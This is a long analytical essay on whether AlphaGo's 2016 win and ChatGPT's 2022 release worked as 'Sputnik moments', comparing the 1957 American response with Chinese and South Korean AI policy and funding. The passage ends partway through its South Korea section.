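# AlphaGo in 2016 and ChatGPT in 2022 as "Sputnik moments" for expectations about AI

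## What a Sputnik moment is, and the two events

A Sputnik moment is an event that convinces a country or a field that it has fallen behind, or has misjudged a technology, and must respond. The name comes from Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term is usually applied to two events. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned company DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on almost any subject. Both events made many people reconsider AI, though different aspects of it. It helps to start with the original Sputnik, because historians have had more than sixty years to debate how much it changed.

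### October 1957 and the American response

Sputnik was an aluminium sphere 22 inches across that weighed 183 pounds. It circled the Earth every 96 minutes, transmitting a radio beep. The Soviet and American governments had already announced plans to launch satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. According to the historian Roger Launius's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, at a Washington conference days before the launch, Soviet officials hinted that theirs was only weeks away. The American project, Vanguard, was late and over budget, and its first satellite was to weigh 3.5 pounds.

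The United States then suffered two more setbacks. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog. On 6 December the first Vanguard satellite rocket rose a few feet and exploded on live television. The United States finally reached orbit with Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958. The administration also changed how the country ran its research. A week after Explorer 1's launch, in February, the Department of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (today DARPA). President Eisenhower signed the act that created NASA, the civilian space agency, on 29 July. On 2 September, according to Peterson (2019), he signed the National Defense Education Act, which put federal money into science, mathematics and language teaching and into student loans. NASA began work on 1 October.

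In his essay, Launius calls the public mood "hysteria" and compares the effect on opinion to that of Pearl Harbor. He gives a milder account in Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments* (2017), where a reporter interviewed him sixty years after the launch. There he says that people found the first satellite exciting and became really worried only after Sputnik 2 and the Vanguard failure. He recalls that journalists at Eisenhower's news conference the week after the launch asked a couple of questions about the satellite, then moved on to school desegregation in Little Rock.

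Polls from the time fit the calmer version better. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them at a meeting a year after the launch, the minutes of which were published as *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). Gallup found that only about half of its respondents were surprised by the satellite. In a sample from Washington and Chicago, half thought it a blow to American prestige, and 60 per cent expected the United States to make the next great advance. In an Opinion Research Corporation survey, 13 per cent said the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent said it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent said it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65 per cent believed the United States could launch its own satellite within thirty days (it took nearly four months). Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it "occurred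 in Washington and not among the general public", and that Washington had followed the newspapers' lead. NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone* supports his account, reporting that the furor took several days to build while opinion-makers worked out what the launch meant for national security.

Michael's figures are limited because some come from a single city or state and all of them come through one man's summary. Also, 49 per cent, the share who thought the country was behind to some degree, is not a small number. Wilkinson, in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, agrees that American media in many ways created the crisis, but he also describes the fear as widely held among the public, commentators and members of Congress. He works mainly from newspapers, magazines and readers' letters, and people who write to the editor are not a random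 sample of the public. On balance, it seems the press and politicians led the alarm and a large minority of the public shared it in a milder form.

Some politicians found Sputnik useful. Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on defence and space programmes in November 1957. Launius thinks his concern was legitimate but that he also saw a chance to hurt a Republican president. The education act is the clearest case of politicians using Sputnik to advance an existing project. In the Senate Historical Office interview *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, explained that the Senate had for years passed bills for federal aid to schools and the House had killed them. After Sputnik he wrote a memo urging his chairman, Lister Hill, to tie education to defence. He was proud of the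 result, though he called the title, which he had invented, "God-awful". In the House, Carl Elliott was already travelling to hearings on education when the news came. An aide remembered his reaction as "This is our chance to do something" in WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*.

Accounts differ on how much of the act existed before Sputnik. The Senate Historical Office's short career summary, *Stewart E. McClure*, describes him suggesting a defence label for a bill already under consideration. McClure remembered the staff collecting proposals from scientific societies and others in the weeks after the launch and having a new bill by January. In both accounts, supporters had long wanted federal money, and Sputnik made it very hard to vote against.

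The creation of NASA is a stronger example of someone changing course. Eisenhower had played down the satellite and resisted several plans for a new space organisation. On 4 February 1958 he relented and asked his science adviser, James Killian, for a plan. Even then, the new agency grew out of an existing one, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, founded in 1915.

The belief behind all this activity was at least partly mistaken, so a Sputnik moment can change policy for decades without giving people an accurate picture of where they stand. Erik Conway, a NASA historian, argues in Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007) that the Soviet Union looked ahead because its rockets were bigger, but the United States was leading. Better electronics allowed American engineers to build lighter warheads, which needed less lift. Killian's assessment for Eisenhower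 in December 1957, which Wilkinson quotes, was less flattering. He thought the country was probably behind in missiles, but because it had started later and not because its technology was worse.

### Three questions, and two kinds of belief

The 1957 record suggests three questions to ask of any event called a Sputnik moment: whether attention rose, whether anyone acted who would not have acted otherwise, and which beliefs changed.

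Attention is the easiest to measure and to overrate. Before Sputnik, about 17 per cent of people surveyed in Baltimore had a realistic idea of what an earth satellite was. That figure barely changed afterwards, despite the enormous volume of popular science in print.

The question about action is harder because it requires judging what would have happened without the event. If a plan already existed and its supporters lacked only votes or money, the event probably brought it forward or got it approved. If an opponent gave in, as Eisenhower did over the space agency, there is a stronger case that the event caused the result. It also matters who is making the claim. McClure had good reason to remember a public "fretting in the streets", because public worry made his memorandum effective.

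*Expectations about standing* are beliefs about which country or company leads in AI, and *expectations about timing* are beliefs about when AI will match or exceed people at most tasks. Either can change without the other. An official in Beijing might watch an American-owned program win at Go and decide that China is badly behind, while still thinking that machines able to do her job are fifty years away. A researcher might shorten his estimate from fifty years to ten without having any view on which country will get there first.

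The shock of Sputnik was mainly about national standing. According to DocsTeach, a teaching site with documents from the American national archives, the officials Eisenhower called together just after the launch did not think the Soviet Union had made a great scientific advance, but they worried about the growing competition in high technology. George Reedy, an aide to Johnson, summed up the general feeling when he said that the Russians had taken four years to catch up with the American atomic bomb and nine months to catch up with the hydrogen bomb, and that now the Americans were trying to catch up. Most of the poll questions that Michael reported were also about prestige, who was ahead, or who would make the next advance. The United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), an informal analysis from less than two weeks after the launch, concluded that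 American prestige had taken a severe blow abroad and that allies were concerned about the military balance. Gallup found American prestige down in six of the seven foreign cities it surveyed, according to The Globalist's *America and Sputnik*.

Henry Richter, a rocket engineer who worked on Explorer 1, recalled fifty years later that he and his colleagues had not expected a satellite so soon. But both countries had planned to launch satellites in 1957 or 1958, so Sputnik came only months earlier than expected. It was much more surprising that the Soviet Union launched first.

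With AI, beliefs about timing are harder to pin down because people disagree about what is supposed to arrive. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at about human level or above, but definitions vary, sometimes enough to shift a forecast by many years. Surveys of AI researchers have used a stricter term, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), for the point at which unaided machines can do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers. A *narrow system* performs only one kind of task, however well. AlphaGo was a narrow system, and people said so at the time. A commentator in Los Angeles Times' *AlphaGo beats human Go champ in milestone for artificial intelligence* (2016) told readers uneasy about the result that this was not "general purpose intelligence" and that developers still built AI mostly for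 narrow purposes.

### The matches and the release

Go is a board game for two, more than 2,500 years old by tradition. The players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The rules are short, but programmers struggled with the game for decades, for two reasons. The first is the number of possible positions. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which gives at most 3<sup>361</sup> arrangements, or about 10<sup>172</sup>; usual estimates for the number of atoms in the observable universe are around 10<sup>80</sup>. Computers had beaten the best chess players largely by searching through huge numbers of moves, but in Go that kind of search takes too long to be useful. The second reason is that it is hard to tell who is winning. A chess program can estimate this fairly well by counting pieces,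 whereas Go stones are all alike and a stone's worth depends on the stones around it, sometimes on the far side of the board. *AlphaGo의 인공지능* ("AlphaGo's artificial intelligence"), by 김, 안 and 추 (2016) of a South Korean software policy institute, gave the same two reasons in the month before the Seoul match, and added that people had expected humans to stay ahead at Go for some time. According to Guinness World Records' *First AI to beat a 9-dan professional Go player*, the general assumption was that this lead would last about another decade.

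In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October. Many Go players discounted that result because Fan ranked far below the world's best. Lee Sedol, who had eighteen world titles, predicted that he would beat AlphaGo in a landslide. Lee played AlphaGo in Seoul over five games between 9 and 15 March 2016. AlphaGo settled the match by winning the first three games, and it won 4–1 overall, losing only the fourth. A later version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen on 23–27 May 2017.

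OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website. It ran on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, which people can ask in words to do many different tasks. Unlike the AlphaGo matches, the release had no opponent or score, and anyone with an internet connection could try the system.

### Where the label came from

The description of AlphaGo as a Sputnik moment seems to date from a July 2017 New York Times story about China's new national AI plan, published sixteen months after the Seoul match. In the version published by AI Business as *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*, two professors describe the Go defeat as "a sort of Sputnik moment for China" that opened the way for new research money. The reporter was paraphrasing, so the word "Sputnik" may not have been theirs. Quartz noted that the Times did not name the professors and that both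 had advised China on AI. The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world’s first AI* (2017) said that they had helped to shape the plan. The professors were well placed to know what had motivated officials, but they also had an interest in the plan looking like a response to a major event.

Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) dropped the earlier hedge, "sort of", and described a Go "debacle" that had led China to a Sputnik moment. The following year Kai-Fu Lee, a former AI researcher who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, brought the phrase to a much wider audience in his book *AI Superpowers*. He was more careful than many who repeated it, writing that the Chinese reaction "didn't quite rival" the American one of 1957 and that most Americans had barely noticed the Seoul match. In all these uses, the shock is to China and the claim is about national standing.

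Commentators often used other comparisons for ChatGPT. Chinese AI experts and investors called it a "moon landing" moment, Jiang reported in *ChatGPT is a ‘moon landing’ moment for AI, Chinese experts say*. South China Morning Post's *Can AI give China the upper hand to surpass the US* mentions the "so-called iPhone moment". In the United States, *The Generative AI Moment*, from SCSP, a policy group concerned with competition with China, predicted that historians would date the start of an "AI Era" to 2023. A moon landing is a feat and an iPhone is a product that changes a market, and neither comparison implies that anyone was caught unprepared. "Sputnik moment" returned to the headlines in January 2025, when a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had supposedly caught the United States unprepared.

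## China after AlphaGo and after ChatGPT

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 national AI plan), which committed to making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. People who call AlphaGo a Sputnik moment for China usually mean that it caused this plan. There is reasonable evidence that the Lee Sedol match affected Chinese officials. But companies, provinces and at least one prominent businessman were pushing for AI before the match, so it seems more likely to have helped the plan along than to have started it.

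### The case for AlphaGo

The two professors who advised the government gave the closest thing to a first-hand account. In the New York Times story that AI Business reprinted, they said that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians in China, and that the government was preparing a multibillion-dollar programme for start-ups, academic research and "moonshot" projects. It is less clear which match they credited for the funding. The reporter described Lee's defeat in Seoul, then Ke Jie's in Wuzhen in May 2017, and then wrote that "the event" had opened the way for new funds. Quartz, summarising the story at the time, attributed the effect to "these Go defeats". Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a University of Oxford report on Chinese AI policy, took the professors to mean the Seoul match. The difference matters because the matches were fourteen months apart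 and most of the work on the plan happened between them.

The best-known account comes from Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who popularised the Sputnik comparison. Lee wrote that China caught "artificial intelligence fever" overnight after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, and that the five games drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers. He worked in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, where he could watch investors and founders react, but his fund was also investing in the boom he described.

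The 280 million figure is almost certainly wrong as a count of Chinese viewers. In April 2016 John Power, a correspondent for an American Go newsletter, reported it as Google's estimate of the cumulative live audience for all five games, covering YouTube as well as internet and television broadcasts in the Far East. That would include viewers in South Korea and Japan, and a cumulative total would normally count someone who watched every game five times. The average would be 56 million viewers a game. Google's other figures are smaller. In a post after the match, it claimed "tens of millions" of viewers for the live streams in China and 200 million page views for a hashtag about the match on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Mcdonald (2017), in *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*, reported Google's figure of 60 million people watching online in China. All these figures come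 from Google, which staged the match. Still, 60 million would be a huge audience for a board game, about one in twelve of China's internet users at the time.

Chinese interest in AI also seems to have risen in search data. *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (DeNisco Rayome, 2019), a TechRepublic article that the Boston Global Forum reprinted, quoted Ding on Baidu Trends, a tool for tracking searches on China's largest search engine. He said that searches for "artificial intelligence" spiked after the Seoul match, and that a similar spike followed later that year after the White House published three reports on AI. He gave no numbers, so the size and duration of the spikes are unclear. But the second spike suggests that the match was not the only thing drawing Chinese attention to AI in 2016.

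The last piece of evidence is the censorship of the Ke Jie match. The authorities blocked the live video and, according to Gabriele de Seta, forbade websites to cover the match in any form, including text commentary and photographs. Following Ding, he thinks they were probably worried that a Chinese player's defeat by an American program would hurt national pride. Mcdonald's report for the Associated Press suggests a different motive. Google had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 in a dispute over censorship and hacking, and relations were still bad. Chinese newspapers and websites briefly reported that Ke had lost the first game, but none of them named Google. That fits a quarrel with the company better than concern about national pride, though both explanations are guesses, since officials keep such orders secret. The block is evidence that the match was politically sensitive, but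 not much evidence of where the plan came from.

### What the plan set out

The State Council set goals for three dates, each with a target for the size of the AI industry. The sums below are from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). A trillion yuan was then worth about 150 billion US dollars.

| By | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
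| 2025 | Make major theoretical breakthroughs and lead the world in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Roughly, the core industry makes AI technology and the related industries use it, but Ding found the line between them fuzzy. He compared the 2020 target with one consultancy's estimate for 2017 and calculated that the core industry would have to grow tenfold in three years. It probably grew less than that. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, collected estimates for 2020 that ranged from 40 to 160 billion yuan, most of them far below the target.

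The plan is mainly about China's standing in AI. In its opening section, the State Council ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents and claimed a lead in speech and image recognition. It then admitted that China trailed developed countries, and listed basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips among the things China lacked. The goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 concern industries, research, laws and China's rank in the world. They include no date by which machines should match people at most tasks, and they show no sign that AlphaGo changed what Chinese officials believed about the arrival of general AI.

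AlphaGo does not appear in the opening section either. The State Council justified the plan there by citing the AI strategies of other developed countries and China's own economic needs. The omission is weak evidence against AlphaGo's influence, because the Chinese government would be unlikely to credit an American company in its own plan.

### What was already under way

About six months after the plan's release, Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese defence technology, traced its history in *China's AI Agenda Advances*, published in The Diplomat. Most of the dates below come from her or Ding, and the provincial figures come from Zeng.

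| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013–14 | The search company Baidu opens a deep-learning institute, then an AI laboratory in Silicon Valley |
| 2015 | Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, proposes a state-funded "China Brain" plan; ten provincial governments issue eleven AI plans |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Central agencies issue an "Internet Plus" AI plan for 2016–2018 |
| By July 2016 | Central authorities approve the drafting of a national AI plan |
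| August 2016 | A five-year science plan includes fifteen "megaprojects", none of them devoted to AI |
| Late 2016 | The White House publishes three reports on AI |
| February or May 2017 | "AI 2.0" becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council completes the plan on the 8th and releases it on the 20th |

The Ke Jie match cannot have started the plan, because the authorities had approved the drafting ten months earlier. Kai-Fu Lee stressed that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke resigned his last game. But the drafters had worked on the text for most of a year and finished it only six weeks after that game. The match might have affected some late wording or how officials presented the plan, but probably not much else.

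The Lee Sedol match is a better candidate, since it preceded the approval by up to four months. But two sets of ideas that fed into the plan may well be older than the match, and one certainly is. Robin Li made his proposal in 2015 as a delegate to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government. He wanted heavy state investment in AI, including support for capable companies to build open platforms that others could use, and he said he would welcome military funding. Kania observed that the eventual plan resembles his proposal, "coincidentally (or perhaps not)", and thought that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, the country's largest internet companies, may have helped shape it.

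The other source was research on AI strategy led by Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Kania wrote that the new plan built on this work, but does not say when it began. If Pan's group started before March 2016, AlphaGo cannot have given them the idea and at most drew attention to their work. *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, written by experts who worked on the plan, gives the plan's period as 2015–2030, which would fit a start in 2015. This is thin evidence, since they might have chosen the year for some other reason.

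The "Internet Plus" plan of May 2016 also casts doubt on the claim that AlphaGo prompted the government's interest in AI. It appeared two months after the Seoul match, and Zeng lists four central bodies behind it, including the main economic planning agency. Four agencies are unlikely to have drafted and agreed a three-year plan from scratch in that time. According to Ding, the plan aimed for an AI market worth "hundreds of billions" of yuan. Central agencies therefore already had an AI target of about the same order of magnitude as the State Council's first one, although the two may have counted different things.

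### What the Seoul match can still explain

Kania concluded that the match appeared to have "catalyzed in part" the decision to write the plan. She thought it had shown Chinese leaders how sophisticated Western AI was at a time when China had fewer advances of its own, and that the place of Go in Chinese culture added to their interest. In DeNisco Rayome's article, she added a military reason, which was that Go resembles warfare in its strategy and tactics, so a program's mastery of it might imply that AI could help with decisions in war.

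In the same history, though, Kania wrote that the first push for a national strategy may well have come from private companies, and that the White House reports made China look further behind. She told DeNisco Rayome that the reports received more attention in China than in the United States, because Chinese readers took them as a sign that Washington was about to launch a major national strategy, which it did not do at the time. So the match was one of several influences. It may have hastened the plan, raised AI's priority in government, or increased funding.

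The timing best supports the idea that AlphaGo's win made the plan come sooner. Pan's group may already have had material to offer, officials had just seen a foreign program win at a game many Chinese people care about, and the approval followed within four months. The American education act of 1958 passed in much the same way. But nobody, including the two professors who commented, has described how the approval was given, which weakens the case.

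The evidence is mixed on whether the match convinced China's leadership that AI was a top priority. AI was not among the fifteen megaprojects of August 2016, five months after the match. That is some evidence against it, although officials presumably wrote much of that plan before the match. AI became the sixteenth megaproject after the White House reports. Ding dates the addition to February 2017, while Kania writes that the science ministry announced the decision in May; they could both be right if the announcement came three months after the decision. Premier Li Keqiang also mentioned AI in his annual report to the legislature for the first time in 2017. All of this came close to a year or more after the Seoul match, so the White House reports are about as likely as AlphaGo to have prompted it.

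The professors were talking about government funds, and megaproject status did bring substantial funding. The plan's effect on private investment is less clear. Kai-Fu Lee wrote that Chinese investors answered the plan's call by supplying 48 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, but more than half of that year had passed when the plan came out. The totals also depended on a few very large deals. Figures from ABI Research in DeNisco Rayome's article show Chinese AI start-ups raising nearly 5 billion dollars in 2017 and American ones 4.4 billion, but the Chinese total came from 19 investments and the American total from 155. The boom had also begun before the plan, since Ding cited figures showing that China gained more AI companies and more AI investment in 2014–2016 than in all earlier years together.

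Ding and Zeng both put much less weight on the central government than the Sputnik story requires. Ding called the Seoul match "one turning point" in China's view of AI, but the first of several myths he listed was that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 plan. He told Klotz in *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* that local governments and private companies had already invested heavily and that the central government was "just following in their wake".

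Zeng, a political scientist, goes further and argues that the plan was an upgrade of local initiatives whose backers wanted economic growth and gave little thought to rivalry with the United States. By his count, fourteen provinces had announced twenty AI plans by the end of 2016. All fourteen announced more after July 2017, and many of the new plans continued old ones under a new label, which let local officials claim central support for what they were already doing. The targets show how little coordination there was. Eleven provinces set 2020 targets for their core AI industries totaling 344 billion yuan, more than double the national target for all thirty-one.

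Zeng has strong evidence of what happened after the plan but weaker evidence of what came before it. Eleven of the twenty early plans date from 2015, and Guangdong announced its plan for "intelligent manufacturing" in February 2016, a month before the Seoul match. Zeng gives no months for the other 2016 plans, so some of them may have come after the match. It is also unclear how much the early plans had to do with AI in the sense that AlphaGo made famous. The Guangdong plan is his main example, and he complains that the term AI has become too vague to be much use. Even though local governments moved first, the match may have helped persuade officials in Beijing in 2016 that the scattered local schemes deserved a national plan.

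The science ministry also had a bureaucratic reason to welcome a foreign shock. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the plan, saw the ministry as the force behind it. The ministry had been losing influence, and the plan tied AI to nearly all of its other programmes and gave it a new office to run the work. Creemers compared the text to a Christmas list, with some passages included only to keep other departments happy. He thought its main purpose was to deal with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country.

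The Sputnik label is politically useful in China. Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, drew on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang. She argues that international investors and China's development-minded state have come to talk about AI in much the same way, while practice varies with local politics and with who is involved. This would help explain why the story of an overnight awakening has lasted. Investors can use it to argue that a vast market is opening, officials can use it to argue that the nation must catch up, and neither group has much reason to mention Guangdong's manufacturing plan.

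The Seoul match probably brought the plan forward and made it easier to win support for. Even without the match, China would quite likely have had a national AI plan by about 2018, because companies and provinces were pushing for one and the White House had set an example.

### ChatGPT and the rush to build models

ChatGPT's effect on Chinese companies is easier to establish. The experts and investors who compared it to a moon landing implied that their own side was like the Soviet Union in 1969, which had been working on a moon landing when the United States got there first. The comparison fits Baidu, which had been training language models under the name Ernie since 2019. Its largest model of 2021 had 260 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than the 175 billion of GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT's technology developed. But when ChatGPT came out, Baidu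 had no chatbot of comparable quality to offer the public.

Robin Li presented Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT's release. Alibaba and SenseTime, a company known for image recognition, showed their own systems in April. In August Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT's success seemed to have surprised China's technology giants, despite a decade of heavy investment in AI, and that they were rushing to catch up. Early comparisons of Ernie Bot with ChatGPT were unflattering. By the summer Baidu claimed that its system did better than OpenAI's in Chinese, but the company was promoting its own product.

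There is a stronger case that ChatGPT prompted Chinese companies to release chatbots than that AlphaGo prompted the 2017 plan. Within a few months of each other, several companies launched chatbots that closely imitated ChatGPT, which had surprised them. They would surely have kept working on language models anyway, but it is much less likely that so many would have prioritized chatbots so quickly.

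The government's first response was quick but small. On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy-making group, held a regular meeting on the economy. The official summary included a one-line instruction to officials to take the development of general AI seriously, foster innovation and guard against risks. Given its wording and timing, the instruction was very likely a response to ChatGPT and the models that followed it.

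The Politburo's meaning is less certain, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence" but can also mean general-purpose AI, a system with many uses, which ChatGPT already was. If the Politburo meant the latter, it was simply endorsing the sort of product that Baidu had just launched. Either way, it gave no view of when machines might match people. The line shows that the subject had reached the top of the party, but not that the leadership had come to expect such machines sooner.

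Regulators acted at about the same time. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the internet, published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) on 11 April 2023. It issued the final version with six other agencies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. The final version was milder than the draft. It exempted research and products not offered to the public. The draft would also have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, while the final version required them to take effective steps to improve it.

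As in 2016, some of this had begun before the event. On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the same regulator and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", their term for machine-made media. Those rules already covered chatbots and automatic writing, and ChatGPT prompted a second, more specific set. The softening of the second set between April and July may reflect expectations about AI. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the balance between control and growth in Chinese AI policy has shifted with the country's view of its own technological and economic position. If leaders loosen control when they think China is behind, we would expect them to soften the rules during a race to match an American product.

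### The chip controls came first

One of the largest influences on Chinese AI in 2023 predated ChatGPT. On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted the sale to China of the most advanced chips for training AI, along with equipment for making advanced chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT fifty-four days later, so the controls cannot have been a response to it. China's anxiety about chips also predated ChatGPT. The State Council had listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses in 2017, and Ding later told Klotz that China had 4 per cent of the world market for hardware, compared with 50 per cent for the United States.

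The effects of ChatGPT and of the US export controls are hard to separate. ChatGPT gave Chinese companies a reason to train large models just after Washington had made it harder for them to buy the necessary chips. A company that rushed out a chatbot in March 2023 was probably reacting to ChatGPT, while a ministry that funded domestic chip-making that year would have had the export controls to worry about even if ChatGPT had never existed. For cases in between, such as a provincial subsidy for computing centres, the date alone is not enough to tell which was the cause.

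The chip export controls also affect how to interpret Chinese claims about the country's standing in AI. Before October 2022, a Chinese model that lagged an American one suggested that the researchers were behind, but afterwards it might equally mean that they had fewer chips.

### General AI in Chinese policy in 2026

Chinese policy since then has leaned towards putting AI to use. In its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025, the State Council called for using AI across industry, research, public services and daily life. It aimed for new AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Like the 2017 targets, these concern the spread of AI through the economy, and the State Council set no date for AGI.

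Some prominent Chinese figures describe this as a deliberate contrast with the United States. According to a summary of an interview by Campbell (2026) for Time, Robin Li called China's AI policy pragmatic and focused on applications, and likened the American pursuit of AGI to the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. But in 2015 Li had asked for a state-funded national AI project and said that military money would be welcome. In the translated essay *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di compared the American approach to a religious quest for "the singularity", the moment when machines surpass people.

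Both men may well believe this, but it is also a convenient view. Li's company sells applications, and China still has trouble getting the best chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a set of analyses from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes limited access to these chips as a constraint on training models, running them and testing their safety. China therefore has good reason to concentrate on what it can do with the models it has, whatever its leaders think about AGI. The preference for applications isn't universal either, as the founder of DeepSeek, among others, has named AGI as his company's goal. The emphasis on applications is therefore poor evidence that Chinese leaders think AGI is far off, since they could expect it within ten years and still choose much the same policy because they lack the chips to race for it.

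## South Korea after AlphaGo and after ChatGPT

President Park Geun-hye herself linked AlphaGo to South Korean government policy, whereas the evidence for such a link in China is largely what two unnamed professors told a reporter. On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee Sedol's last game against AlphaGo in Seoul, Park announced that the government would spend 1 trillion won (about 840 million US dollars) on AI by 2020. The match almost certainly prompted the announcement, but it explains less of the spending, because ministries had already budgeted for or planned much of it. Government spending on AI grew far more after ChatGPT, though officials have mostly given other reasons for the increase.

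### The AlphaGo shock

South Koreans call the public and political reaction to the match the "AlphaGo shock". Lee was a national champion playing at home, in a game that is a source of cultural pride. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quoted a Korean headline from that week describing the "horrifying evolution" of AI. The Go correspondent of the JoongAng Ilbo, a national newspaper, said that one night during the match was very gloomy and that many people drank.

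Commentators soon turned from the game to South Korea's position in technology. On 14 March, the day before the last game, the Hyundai Research Institute (현대경제연구원) published *AI시대, 한국의 현주소는?* (2016) ("The AI era: where does Korea stand?"), which called for the country to take a leading position in AI. In the same week ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, cited a state agency's estimate that the country was 2.6 years behind the leaders in AI. On 16 March a JoongAng Ilbo editorial, translated in the Korea JoongAng Daily as *The AlphaGo shock*, blamed the lag on the country's dependence on hardware, especially memory chips, and on a government that still looked down on software.

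The editorial writers also thought AI would help or replace people in other areas "faster than we expect". The public seems to have worried about this too. In 2017 Korea Exposé, an English-language magazine, reported that nearly nine in ten South Koreans expected the "fourth industrial revolution", a loose term for AI, robotics and related technologies, to shrink the job market, and that 76 per cent feared for their own jobs. Without a similar poll from before the match, it is hard to say how much of that worry came from AlphaGo. The question was also vague, since 90 per cent of Korean firms in another survey knew little or nothing about the fourth industrial revolution.

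### What Park announced, and how much was new

Park's announcement had three parts: the trillion won, a research institute near Seoul, and a council of twenty officials and industry experts. Samsung, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, the internet company Naver and the telecoms companies SKT and KT would share the institute. According to Futurism, each planned to put in about 3 billion won, and the science ministry would pay for core research projects once they had set the institute up. The council's remit went well beyond AI. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* quotes Park as wanting the council to "drastically enhance productivity" in research spending generally. Gizmodo, citing the journal Nature, reports that she also called Korean society "ironically lucky", because it had learned the importance of AI from the AlphaGo shock before it was too late.

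The best account of the money comes from a researcher at KISTEP, the state institute that evaluates research spending. In 2016 이, in *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구* ("A study on setting investment priorities in intelligent information"), added up what the government was already spending on AI research and projected it forward:

| | Billion won |
|---|---|
| AI research budget for 2016 | 135.2 |
| Projected total for 2016–2020 without the new plan | 744.1 |
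| Announced total for 2016–2020 | 1,000 |
| Difference | 255.9 |

So about a quarter of the trillion won was new. The increase is larger if we exclude 2016, when the budget was already fixed. That leaves 864.8 billion won for the next four years, or about 216 billion a year, which is 60 per cent more than the 2016 budget and 42 per cent more than projected for those four years. This was a substantial rise for researchers who received the money, though far smaller than the rise from almost nothing that the headline figure suggested.

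Some reports gave a total of 3.5 trillion won, which included 2.5 trillion from companies on top of the government's 1 trillion. The six companies contributed about 18 billion won to the institute, less than 1 per cent of the private share. The larger total therefore seems to reflect hopes for private investment rather than committed money.

The budget categories were also broad. The largest item in 2016 was brain science and engineering, at 47.6 billion won. Machine learning, in which programs improve by training on data, was central to AlphaGo but received 2.9 billion, or about 2 per cent of the total. Experts 이 surveyed ranked it the most important of the core AI technologies. After the announcement, ministries and companies competed fiercely for the money, and some relabelled existing projects as AI. A later rise in "AI spending" might therefore partly reflect new labels, as it did in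 the Chinese provinces.

### What ministries had already planned

Gizmodo reported that the research institute was already being planned and that AlphaGo's win had sped it up. ETNews partly confirms this. In an article about events on 14 March, before Park spoke, it reported that the science ministry would support a privately run institute for "intelligence information technology", due to open in the first half of the year. AlphaGo had already played four of its five games by then, so the article does not prove that the plan was older than the match. But it is hard to believe that the ministry thought of the institute, named it and chose an opening date in the five days since the match began.

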